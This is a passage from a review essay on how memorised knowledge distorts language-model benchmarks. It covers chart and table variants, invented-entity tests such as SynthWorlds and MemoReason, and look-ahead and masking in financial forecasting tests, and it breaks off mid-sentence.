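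The researchers also selected questions answered correctly on the redrawing instead of the published chart, and accuracy on the ChartMuseum variants was nearly the same, at 52.8 percent. This doesn't remove the effect of luck, because each question is still selected for one successful attempt. Comparing redrawings with variants across all the questions is a better way to measure the effect of new data. In that comparison, average accuracy on ChartMuseum falls from 44.9 percent on the redrawings to 36.2 percent on the variants.

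Repeating the test does little to rule out random error. The researchers ran five GPT models twice more on ChartMuseum and looked at questions that a model had answered correctly for the published chart but incorrectly for at least one variant. Of 321 such cases, 216 recurred in both extra runs, but the variant it got wrong could differ each time. A model with a 20 percent chance of misreading any variant would get at least one of ten wrong about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so many cases would recur even if every error were random.

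### Explanations that repeat the original chart

The researchers compared the written explanations that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for the published ChartMuseum charts and for the variants. They used all the stale answers from these models and an equal number of new wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini scored how far each explanation reused specific claims about the original chart, from 0 to 100. It wasn't told which answers were stale. Each model's average score was between 86 and 89 for the stale answers and between 58 and 66 for the new wrong answers.

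The models saw each chart in a separate query, so they could not have copied their earlier explanations. However, two explanations that reach the same answer will naturally make similar claims. If both conclude that one line has the highest peak, both will probably describe that line as the highest. A better comparison would be with variants where the model correctly repeated its original answer.

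One chart shows activities as coloured bands along an axis of ages, with red bands for "Time Wasters". On the published chart, "Watching TV" is the longest red band. On a variant, a different activity has the longest red band, but all three models still answered "Watching TV". GPT-5.4's explanation was almost word for word the one it gave for the published chart.

The other two explanations look less like recall. Claude wrote that watching TV started at about age 1 or 2 on the published chart and at about 3 or 4 on the variant. Gemini put the start at about 6 on the published chart and 4 on the variant. Two models that remembered the chart's data would be unlikely to disagree by four years about where the band began. They seem to have read both charts roughly and reached the same conclusion. The researchers point out that the bands have irregular shapes and no marked endpoints, and that the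 variant's similar overall shape makes the change easy to miss. General knowledge could also have helped, since people plausibly spend more years watching television than going to concerts.

### Memory as an explanation for stale answers

Models do sometimes answer from prior knowledge instead of from the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. Leading models counted such features correctly only 17 percent of the time on average. Removing the image backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 points. Knowledge of how a thing usually looks differs from memory of a particular picture, but it could make answers stale in the same way.

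Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for charts in *See or Recall*. They tested GPT-4o with a standard set of 53 questions about 12 charts, and also generated a version with random data in the charts. They then removed names, dates and other identifying text from both versions, for instance by replacing company names with letters.

| Data in the chart | Names kept | Names removed |
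|---|---|---|
| Real | 58% | 55% |
| Random | 44% | 62% |

Removing the names made little difference with real data, but raised accuracy by 18 points with random data. In one chart of smartphone market shares with random data, Apple had the smallest share, but GPT-4o tended to answer Lenovo, in line with what it had learned about the real market. It was right 30 percent of the time when the chart showed company names and every time when letters replaced them.

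The names therefore seem to have prompted GPT-4o to recall facts that conflicted with the charts. But removing the names also simplified the questions, which may explain some of the improvement. The results on the real data don't rule this out, because simpler wording might have helped there too, but losing useful recalled facts might have cancelled the benefit.

Evaluators could use the same method on Chartographer's variants. If replacing names with letters removed most of the stale answers but few of the other errors, memory would be a likely cause of the stale answers. The method won't work for every chart, since a US state on a map can be identified by its outline without a label.

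A no-data test would also help for both ChartMuseum and ContraTable. GPT-4o answered only about 16 percent of 1,250 ChartQA questions without the charts, so there may have been little to recall on that benchmark.

### Misreading, chance and favourite answers

A model can also fail to follow a change in a chart when it has nothing to remember. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, generated bar charts with meaningless names and asked two open models for the value of one bar. Both models read about 97 percent of the original charts correctly. When the bar's height changed by one step on the axis, the models read both the original and the changed chart correctly about 95 percent of the time. When the scale of the axis changed instead, this fell to 72 percent for one model and 85 percent for the other. The study does not report how many of the errors repeated the original value,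 so it shows only that such errors don't require memory.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that some models gave the wrong coordinates even for individual data points, and did much better on the rest of the task once they had the correct coordinates.

Chartographer's results by type of question fit this explanation fairly well. When proprietary models had answered the original ChartMuseum question correctly, they got 78.7 percent of variants right on questions about printed text, but only 46.0 percent on questions that required visual judgement. Lucky guesses would produce a difference in this direction if they made up a larger share of the correct original answers on visual questions. Models may also rely more on memory for those questions when they can't read the chart.

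Chance can also produce stale answers. In the earlier four-option example, a third of random errors would be stale. Tang and colleagues required at least four possible answers for each ChartMuseum question, and many questions presumably have more, but chance could still produce a stale share of 22 percent. Many ChartQA questions ask for a figure, such as annual spending on pet food, and a random error would rarely match the original figure. The difference between 22 percent on ChartMuseum and 7 percent on ChartQA may therefore reflect the form of the answers more than any difference in memory.

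Keeping only the charts that a model first answered correctly makes this problem worse. A model that can't read a certain kind of chart might always pick the first name in the legend. With four names, it would be right on about a quarter of the published charts, and the analysis would keep only those. It would pick the same name on their variants, so all of its errors would be stale even though it had memorised nothing.

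Evaluators could check for this with the answers Chartographer has already collected. They could treat one of the variants as the starting chart, select the questions a model got right on it, and count how often the model wrongly repeated its answers on the other nine variants. The model can't have memorised the answers to a chart with newly invented data. If it repeated these answers as often as those from the published charts, memory would not be needed to explain the stale answers. A clearly higher rate for the published charts would be much better evidence of memory than the stale rate alone.

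## MemoReason and SynthWorlds, tests that replace real entities with invented ones

ContraTable and Chartographer change the facts but keep familiar names and labels, which can prompt a model to recall the old facts. SynthWorlds and MemoReason replace the names too. A model has nothing relevant to remember about an invented city in an invented country. If it scores lower with invented names than on the same material with real ones, its knowledge of the real entities was probably helping. When the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, however, models do somewhat worse with invented entities in MemoReason but as well or better with them in SynthWorlds.

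### Two versions of the same world

Gu and colleagues built SynthWorlds from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts (for example, that Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver). They selected about 161,000 connected facts and had a language model write 6,290 articles from them. Each article has two versions with the same sentences, one about real entities and one about invented ones. In the invented version, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

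The new names still show what kind of thing each entity is, so general knowledge remains useful. All dates move by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. Gu and colleagues left out heights, populations and similar figures because they can reveal the real entity. A mountain 8,848 metres tall is recognisable as Everest whether its name is replaced or masked. They also told GPT-5-mini that the invented articles described real entities in disguise, and removed every article whose subject it could identify.

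The main test has 1,200 questions in each version, and each question combines facts from two to four articles. One question is who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the answer is George Vancouver. In the invented version, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis and the answer is Altheon Metronis. A researcher checked 30 pairs of questions and found no problems, but one of the printed questions with real names is about when Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed.

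### The knowledge advantage

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as a simple difference:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

The first measurement was made with no articles in the prompt. It used F1, which scores how much an answer's words overlap with those of the expected answer, from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 with real names and 0.2 with invented ones, an advantage of 21.4 points. The 0.2 also confirms that a model can't guess the invented answers.

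The researchers then gave the models access to the articles in three ways. A model could search them once, alternate between searching and reasoning for up to ten steps, or receive ten articles that included all the ones it needed. The table gives the knowledge advantage in points.

| Model | No articles | One search | Repeated search | All needed articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
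| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that access to documents reduces the advantage of real names but doesn't eliminate it. This held for repeated search, but a single search increased the advantage. When the models had all the articles they needed, the advantage disappeared or reversed. GPT-5-mini, for instance, scored 88.1 with real names and 90.1 with invented ones.

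The advantage during search therefore seems to come from finding information rather than reading it. For GPT-5-mini, a single search found 56 percent of the needed articles when the names were real and 45 percent when they were invented. When a search misses an article, a model may also fill in a real fact from memory, which it can't do for an invented one.

A model's advantage with real names can shrink because its performance got worse. When gpt-oss-20b moved from one search to repeated search, its score fell from 41.0 to 30.7 with real names and from 20.2 to 18.4 with invented ones, because it struggled with the required format. The larger fall with real names reduced the advantage from 20.8 to 12.3 points.

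Gu and colleagues suggest that models did better on the invented articles because memories of the real entities can distract them. GPT-5-mini's two-point difference could be chance, but gpt-oss-20b scored 66.4 with real names and 76.7 with invented ones, a difference much too large to be chance. The scoring may also contribute, because F1 penalises an answer worded differently from the expected one, and a model may know several correct names for a real person but only one for an invented person.

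In a second task, models had to get from one article to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When shown only the links, GPT-5-mini reached the target 50.8 percent of the time with real names and 19.8 percent with invented ones. Showing it the full text of each article raised these figures to 52.3 and 30.6 percent. Text narrowed the advantage of real names for all six models tested, but a gap of 9 to 22 points remained. This is unsurprising, because the text of one article can't fully replace knowing where an unseen article is likely to lead. For example, one model's written reasoning included the fact that Ghent is in Belgium before the model had reached any page that mentioned Belgium.

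### How MemoReason builds its invented versions

MemoReason is a narrower test, in which the prompt always contains the whole passage and an instruction to use only that passage. Tighidet and colleagues took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, including countries, companies, natural disasters and banking rules. They wrote 12 questions about each passage and generated ten versions of it with invented entities, which gives 1,200 questions about real entities and 12,000 about invented ones.

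One of their examples is the Apollo space programme. The dates in the middle column below come from a similar passage in *FedQAS* (2022), a study of reading comprehension. The values in the last column and the questions are invented for illustration.

| | Real version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Main programme | Apollo, 1961 to 1972 | Orvane, 1957 to 1970 |
| Supporting programme | Gemini, 1962 to 1966 | Brellick, 1959 to 1964 |
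| First crewed flight | 1968 | 1965 |
| How many years did the main programme run? | 11 | 13 |
| Did the supporting programme end before the first crewed flight? | Yes | Yes |
| How much did the main programme cost? | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

These questions illustrate the three kinds of answer in MemoReason. Replacing the entities changes the answer to the first question but not the second. The passage doesn't contain the answer to the third, so the model should decline to answer, even if it has memorised what Apollo cost.

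Choosing each new number separately would soon produce nonsense, such as a supporting programme that began after the main one had ended. The researchers therefore preserved the order of dates and numbers and wrote further rules for each passage. For example, if 9 injured and 5 dead make 14 casualties in the original, the invented figures must also add up, and events in consecutive years must stay in consecutive years. New numbers also stay fairly close to the old ones, to avoid implausible values such as a lifespan of 800 years. A program then finds values that satisfy all the rules.

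Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the rules, questions and invented names. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours checking and correcting the drafts, and almost half of the questions or answers needed changes. The researchers also searched the web and Wikipedia to make sure the invented names didn't already exist. They decided case by case whether to reword descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter", which can identify a person even when the name is changed.

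### Lower accuracy on invented entities

All nine models were less accurate on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed. The drop ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points and was statistically significant for every model. These questions cover arithmetic, dates and other inferences. The largest drop Tighidet and colleagues report is 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, counting only the questions that require other inferences.

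The drop is smaller across the whole benchmark because two-thirds of the questions have an answer that stays the same or isn't in the passage. The last column of the table is the error rate on the invented versions divided by the error rate on the real ones.

| Model | Real entities | Invented entities | Gap in points | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 1.78 |
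| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 1.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model in both conditions, but its errors rose from 52 in 1,200 questions to about 92 per 1,200. That is a fall of only three points in accuracy, but a user might notice nearly twice as many mistakes.

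When Claude answered the real version correctly, it got 5.5 percent of the invented versions wrong. When it answered an invented version correctly, it got the real one wrong only 2.1 percent of the time. Random variation would produce both kinds of mismatch about equally often. The difference is in the same direction for all nine models and statistically significant for seven.

### How seldom models repeat the real fact

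Tighidet and colleagues checked how often the models made the extra errors by ignoring the invented passage and answering with the real fact. They report that only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions, depending on the model, repeated the real-world answer, compared with about 22 percent for proprietary models on ChartMuseum.

If recalled facts had caused Claude's lower accuracy on the invented reasoning questions with changed answers, roughly 72 percent of its wrong answers should have been stale, but the reported figure is 2.0 percent. Claude got 325 of these 3,000 questions wrong, or 10.8 percent. Its accuracy was 7.8 points higher on the real versions, so it must have got about 3 percent of those wrong. The 7.8-point difference is about 72 percent of its error rate on the invented versions (7.8/10.8).

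The true share may be higher than reported, because the published rates look like averages over questions. Six models have a rate of exactly 1.0 percent on questions that only require finding a stated fact, although each gave between 41 and 80 wrong answers. One stale answer out of 41 would be 2.4 percent. A rate of 1.0 percent makes more sense as an average over 100 questions, where one question had only stale errors and the other 99 counted as zero. Tighidet and colleagues' appendix describes this kind of averaging for a follow-up test.

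Averaging in this way understates the share for a strong model, because most questions have no wrong answers and count as zero. Claude's average of 2.0 percent over 300 questions is equivalent to about six questions with only stale errors. Each question has ten invented versions, so at most about 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers, or less than a fifth, could have been stale. The maximum share is lower for the other eight models, so direct recall of the real answer is still not the main cause of the errors.

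We should also expect few stale answers because a passage about the Orvane programme contains little that would cue a model to recall Apollo, so a model that misreads the passage is not particularly likely to answer 11. As in ContraTable, memory might still have made up for poor reading of the real passages, which would produce a gap without any stale answers.

To help with this problem, Tighidet and colleagues ran a follow-up test that kept the real names, changed only the numbers and dates, and gave four models the questions whose answers should change. If memory had been making up for misreading, a model would often answer that Apollo ran for 11 years even when the passage gave 1957 to 1970. The reported rates of such stale answers were between 1.95 and 3.22 percent. Even if the averaging hides as many stale answers as possible, they would make up at most 28 percent of Claude's 307 wrong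 answers.

Counting stale answers would miss partial recall, as with ContraTable's join questions. For example, a model could answer 9 years by combining Apollo's remembered start in 1961 with the supplied end in 1970. MemoReason's prompt specifies a single line with the final answer, so the main results contain no intermediate steps to check.

Direct recall probably matters more when a model has memorised a text word for word. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) reports that accuracy on questions about stories fell by up to 45.2 percent when verbatim recall was restricted. A model can identify who is speaking in a scene by remembering the script, but remembering the general history of Apollo helps less with a newly written arithmetic question.

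### Replacing only some of the entities

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen entities in each passage, from 10 to 90 percent of the total. A passage might keep Apollo and NASA but give Kennedy another name and move the first flight. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose to about half. For six of the seven models, accuracy was lowest with 50 to 80 percent replaced and slightly higher when all entities were replaced. Claude scored 91.88 percent with 80 percent replaced and 92.30 percent with full replacement.

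The researchers attribute the low point to conflict between the passage and what a model knows about the entities that are still real. This is plausible, but scores recover by only 0.42 to 0.87 points, and the researchers did not show that the recovery was statistically significant. Picking the lowest of several measured scores also tends to exaggerate the dip. Even if the true scores were the same from 50 percent replacement upwards, the lowest measured score would usually be below the score for full replacement.

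The figures show that most models did no better on passages mixing real and invented entities than on fully invented ones. If unfamiliarity were the only cause of errors, the remaining real names should have made the mixed passages easier.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports a larger loss on a similar mixture. Its questions require several steps, such as who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The question kept the real film, but the supplied passages gave an invented company and founder. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 59.1 percent on the real passages to 50.9 percent on the altered ones for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 35.0 to 24.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. However, a language model both replaced the names and rewrote the sentences, so some of the loss may come from the rewriting. There was also no fully invented version, which would be needed to separate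 the effect of conflict with memorised facts from that of unfamiliar names.

### Longer reasoning

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether a model relies less on familiar material when it works through a problem before answering. They compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a related model trained to write out its reasoning first. The Think model scored 15.0 points higher on the real versions of the reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so the gap between the versions grew by 2.4 points.

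One pair of answers shows how reasoning can help. The invented passage said that Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and that a new system of government was formed in 1949. Asked how many years passed between the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9. OLMo-3-7B-Think found both dates, checked for others, and correctly answered 11.

The two OLMo models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. A cleaner comparison uses GPT-OSS-20B, which has a setting for reasoning effort.

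| Reasoning effort | Real entities | Invented entities | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Moving from low to medium reasoning effort improved both scores, but high effort made both slightly worse. The gap was statistically significant at every setting, but its size did not differ significantly between settings. More reasoning therefore did not close the gap, and the results do not show that it widened it. The main results for both GPT-OSS models use low effort, so those scores understate what the models can do.

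### Whether the invented versions are harder

MemoReason's gap is good evidence for a familiarity effect only if the invented passages are otherwise no harder than the real ones. The questions with unchanged answers provide one check, because they use the same invented passages. If the invented names made the passages harder to follow, accuracy should fall about as much on these questions as on those with changed answers. For reasoning questions with unchanged answers, the change in accuracy ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, and only three of the nine models had a statistically significant drop. The average drop was about 2 points, compared with about 7 on questions with changed answers.

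General difficulty can therefore explain only a small part of the main gap, if the two sets of questions are otherwise comparable. They may not be, because an answer that stays the same when every name and number changes has to be something like "yes" or a simple count, which may be easier to guess or to get right after a partial misreading.

Invented names could still make it harder to produce an answer that contains one. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions that only require finding a stated fact and whose answers changed. Six of these nine drops were statistically significant. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by 7.8 points on these questions and by 8.0 points on reasoning questions. Some of what looks like weaker reasoning may therefore be trouble finding or copying unfamiliar details.

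Some replacements also remove useful meaning. The passage about Velanthor appears to be based on the article on France, and its 1949 event on the founding of the Fifth Republic. The invented version replaces the republic with the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" but still describes it as a semi-presidential system. Readers would recognise a republic as a form of government, but "council" suggests a committee, so the sentence is harder to follow whether or not the model knows French history.

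#### Names and numbers separately

Tighidet and colleagues tried to separate the effects of new names from those of new numbers and dates on the 400 questions with unchanged answers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and 0.6 when only the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 1.7 points with new names and 4.5 with new numbers and dates. OLMo-3-7B-Think had no statistically significant loss in either case. Either kind of replacement can lower scores, but no single explanation fits all three models.

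The table makes a similar comparison for the questions with changed answers, where most of the drop occurs. It compares the number of wrong answers each model gave when only the numbers and dates changed, taken from the follow-up test for stale answers, with the number it gave under full replacement, assuming that both tests used 3,000 questions. The figures for real passages are calculated from the drops in accuracy.

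| Model | Real passages | Only numbers and dates replaced | Everything replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 90 | 307 | 325 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | about 550 | 825 | 745 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | about 750 | 854 | 994 |

Claude made almost as many errors with the real names as with invented ones, and Qwen made more. Hard-to-read names therefore can't explain most of the drop for these two models, though they might for OLMo. Some of the errors in the middle column could occur because the passage contradicts what the model has learned, for example by giving Apollo the wrong dates.

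Harder sums may contribute to the drops, but they can't be the main cause. The new values could make the arithmetic harder if, for example, they replaced round numbers with less round ones. But the drops were only 1.4 to 7.2 points on arithmetic questions, compared with 7.4 to 15.7 on inference questions that did not depend mainly on numbers or dates.

#### Errors in the invented answers

Another possible explanation is that some of the expected answers are wrong. The researchers could check real answers against Wikipedia, but a program calculated the invented ones from formulas. If a formula gives the right answer for Apollo only by coincidence, it will give a wrong one for Orvane. Such errors would explain why scores were lower on changed answers, why models gave few stale answers, and why longer reasoning didn't close the gap.

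If about 8 percent of the invented questions had this problem, that would explain Claude's whole drop on them, but only about half of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's. OLMo got only about 53 percent of the real versions right, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. An 8 percent error rate also seems high after so much checking. One audit found problems in 15 questions, about 1.4 percent of the total at the time, and the researchers corrected them all.

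It should be possible to check the expected answers directly against the published model outputs. If several strong models agree on an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong, the expected answer is worth rechecking.

#### Exposure in training

If familiarity causes the gap, the gap should be larger for passages whose names appeared more often in training. The training text of OLMo-3-7B-Think is public, so Tighidet and colleagues could count how often each name occurred. They found no clear relationship between the average count and the size of the gap (correlation −0.10, confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03).

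This is some evidence against a simple version of the familiarity effect, in which every extra mention helps. It doesn't rule out the effect, because all the passages are about well-known subjects and a model may gain little from seeing a name a million times instead of a hundred thousand. An average over all the names in a passage may also hide the one that matters to a given question. Adding passages about obscure subjects would test this much better.

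### Small gaps and weak models

A model can have a small gap because it does well on the invented passages or because it does badly on both versions. Llama-3.1-8B's overall gap of 1.37 points is less than half of Claude's, but Llama got 23 percent of the invented questions wrong, compared with 8 percent for Claude. Llama also lost 6.6 points on the reasoning questions with changed answers, in line with the other models. Its overall gap is small partly because, on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, it did slightly better on the invented versions than on the real ones.

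The error ratio has the opposite problem, because it makes the same loss look worse for a strong model than for a weak one. If Llama had lost the same 3.37 points as Claude, its error rate would have risen by a factor of only 1.15. Tighidet and colleagues rank models by their accuracy on invented entities and report the gap, the error ratio and the stale rate alongside it. That accuracy is the most useful of the four measures for someone choosing a model to read unfamiliar data.

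### Why the two tests disagree

When the prompt contained all the needed text, invented entities lowered accuracy in MemoReason but not in SynthWorlds. This may be because MemoReason gives each passage a new set of dates and quantities, while SynthWorlds moves every date by the same 39 years and contains few other numbers. That explanation would fit the results for Claude and Qwen, which made most of their additional errors even when the real names were kept.

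MemoReason's real passages come from Wikipedia, so a model may have seen their exact sentences many times. A language model wrote SynthWorlds' articles for the test, so even the version with real names is new text about familiar facts. Part of MemoReason's gap could therefore come from familiarity with the wording of a passage rather than with the people and places in it. Rewriting the real passages in new words would test this. If accuracy then fell to near the level for invented entities, familiar wording would be the likely cause of the gap.

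Neither benchmark uses statistical tables, so how far the results apply to such tables is unclear. The closest condition to an altered unemployment table is the MemoReason one that keeps the real names and changes the numbers and dates. Claude got about 10 percent of the reasoning questions wrong in that condition, compared with about 3 percent for the original passages, even though few of its wrong answers repeated the original figures.

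## Hiding or changing names and dates in financial and economic data

MemoReason can invent its facts because the answers are in the passage. A forecasting test can't do this, since the evaluator has to compare each forecast with what really happened. Researchers who test forecasts on past data still need to prevent look-ahead, in which a model uses knowledge from after the forecast date. They either mask the names and dates but keep the real numbers, or tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Neither method is reliable, and masking works worst when the remaining numbers and text are easy to recognise.

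Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested both methods on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They first measured what it could recall. Like the models described earlier, it recalled unemployment and inflation almost exactly. It also recalled the closing value of the S&P 500 for 8,488 trading days with an average error of 0.61 percent, and got the direction of the daily change right on 81 percent of days. For days after the cutoff, the average error was 16.9 percent, and it got the direction right no more often than chance. Its recall of month-end share prices was worse for less prominent companies, with an average error of 11 percent for the largest fifth of companies and 25 percent for the smallest fifth.

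### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then asked GPT-4o for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. They put this instruction in the system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model), in the user's message, or in both.

| Where the instruction appeared | Average error, 1990–2010 | Average error, 2011–2023 | Later quarters declined |
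|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 0.11 points | 0.05 points | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 0.22 points | 0.61 points | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 0.27 points | 0.59 points | 38 of 51 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system message. GPT-4o answered for nearly every later quarter and was more accurate on those than on quarters before 2010. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model declined to answer for most later quarters and made larger errors on the rest. The paper concludes that such instructions fail, which is fair for the first case but too simple for the other two.

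In those two cases, nearly all of the error came from answers that were too high. A forecaster in 2010 might honestly have made the same mistake by expecting growth to return to its earlier average, and so might a model that remembers the true figures but is imitating such a forecaster.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a general argument. Let *A*(*t*) be the answer a model would give if its training had stopped at date *t*, and *A*(all) the answer the fully trained model gives when instructed to ignore later knowledge. The researcher wants *A*(*t*) but can observe only *A*(all). The model may have produced a correct *A*(all) by forecasting well or recalling the outcome, and an incorrect one because it forecast badly or withheld knowledge of the outcome. Without further assumptions, *A*(all) therefore gives no information about *A*(*t*).

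The argument is valid, but modest assumptions can often rule out one of the explanations. In another test, the researchers set the false cutoff at the end of 2015 and asked the model for daily values of the S&P 500. After that date, the model's values moved in the right direction on 98.1 percent of days. Nobody can forecast the stock market that well, so the model must have been recalling the figures.

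They also tried a cutoff that moved forward each day, so that the model could use everything up to the day before. The average error was 0.81 percent, which they take as a sign that the instruction failed. However, a model that obeyed could also have got a small error by repeating the previous day's value. When the prompt contained the values for the previous two days, GPT-4o's average error was 0.64 percent on dates after its real cutoff. How often the model got the direction of the change right is better evidence. It did so on 70 percent of days with the moving cutoff, compared with 81 percent without any instruction, so the instruction may have had some effect but clearly did not prevent recall.

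### Identifying masked companies

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested masking on chief executives' opening statements from quarterly earnings calls. They replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders, then asked GPT-4o for the company, quarter and year. The masked statement from the furniture maker Ethan Allen still mentioned design centers, a retail division and a change in the tax laws, and GPT-4o correctly identified the company and the first quarter of 2018.

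| Companies | Company identified | Year identified | Quarter and year identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Large companies | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium companies | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small companies | 31% | 33% | 6% |

The figure of 1 percent for Microsoft is strangely low. If GPT-4o got the year right 62 percent of the time and picked one of the four quarters at random, it would get both right about 15 percent of the time. It may have counted quarters differently from the dataset, for example because Microsoft's financial year starts in July or because companies discuss each quarter's results during the next one. If so, the last column understates how precisely GPT-4o could date the statements.

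Companies were harder to identify from short texts. Given a single masked headline about a company in the largest tenth by size, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5 percent of the time. This is five times the rate for random guessing, but always guessing the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0 percent. With at least ten headlines from the same month, GPT-4o's rate for these companies rose to 56 percent.

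The model can work out which company a headline is about without having seen the headline in training. With the grouped headlines, GPT-4o identified the company 21 percent of the time for headlines from before its training cutoff and 29 percent for those from after it. Knowing what a company makes is presumably enough to identify it. Look-ahead becomes possible when the model also knows what happened to the company next.

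### Four levels of masking in a trading test

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which models trade shares in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. A model starts with one million yuan and can trade every day. It receives prices, trading volumes and statistics calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. The benchmark can hide the ticker (the code that identifies a listed company), the date, both or neither.

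The returns are real at every level. A hidden ticker becomes a label such as "asset_0006", which stays the same throughout a run and changes in the next. A hidden date becomes a count of days. When the model looks up a share, software converts the label back to the real ticker, fetches the data and hides the ticker and date again before returning the result.

Zhu and colleagues print examples of the reasons that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave for its trades at each level:

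| Hidden | What the model mentioned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Brands and industries, such as a "liquor leader", and a price jump on a particular past date |
| Ticker | Returns and rankings, with vague remarks about valuation |
| Date | Industries, such as rare earths, as well as returns |
| Ticker and date | Returns, rankings and volatility |

None of the data named a brand or an industry, so those details came from memory. They still appeared when only the date was hidden, but not when the ticker was hidden, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ticker matters more than the date. But they print only three or four examples for each level and report trading returns only for the first and last levels. The returns in the next table are medians over short periods of about 43 trading days.

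| Model | Information available | Nothing hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | Company labels only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | Prepared table of data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | Tools for looking up data | −2.11% | −1.83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tools for looking up data | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools for looking up data | −0.40% | −1.44% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | Tools for looking up data | −2.97% | −4.07% |

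In the first row, the model had no market data. It traded when it was given real tickers and held cash when it was given meaningless labels, so the names alone were enough to prompt trades, although the trades lost money. With tools, masking reduced the returns of three models by 1.0 to 1.3 points and slightly improved those of Step-3.5-Flash. These differences are small compared with the variation in the index's returns, which ranged from −6.5 to +24.3 percent across the ten test periods.

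Higher trading costs may account for most of Claude's decline. Its annual turnover, which counts both purchases and sales, rose from 21.4 times the value of its portfolio to 73.5 times. KTD-FIN charges 0.05 percent on purchases and 0.15 percent on sales, or about 0.10 percent on average. Over 43 of the year's 252 trading days, the extra trading would cost about

(73.5 − 21.4) × 0.10% × 43/252 ≈ 0.9 points

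Without the names, Claude's median return fell by 1.04 points. It also traded much more, for reasons that are unclear, so the lower return does not necessarily mean that it lost the benefit of remembered prices.

#### How often attackers saw through the mask

Zhu and colleagues also gave ten models fully masked data and asked them to identify the share and the date. Each model made up to 200 attempts.

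| What the attacker had to identify | Random guessing | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ticker, in one guess | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Ticker, in five guesses | 1.4% | 10.2% |
| Date, within seven trading days | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Ticker in five guesses and date within seven trading days | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Attackers recovered both the ticker and the date in at most 1.5 percent of attempts, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the mask leaks a negligible amount of information. This seems right for memorised knowledge of how a particular share performed, because a model needs both the ticker and the date to use it. But the best attacker placed the date within seven trading days about eight times as often as chance, and the date alone could help a model decide whether to hold any shares. For example, a model that identified the date as September 2024 might use memorised knowledge that Chinese shares rose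 sharply soon afterwards.

In each attempt, the attacker saw only what a trading model would see on a single day, including some price history. The main trading test lasts 548 trading days with the same labels throughout, so a trading model has far more data for working out the period.

### An undated snapshot of the US economy

Masking was much less effective for ConsumerSim, the system described earlier that forecasts US consumer confidence by simulating households. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, the researchers removed the dates from the information they gave the underlying model, gpt-6-luna. What remained was a snapshot of the economy:

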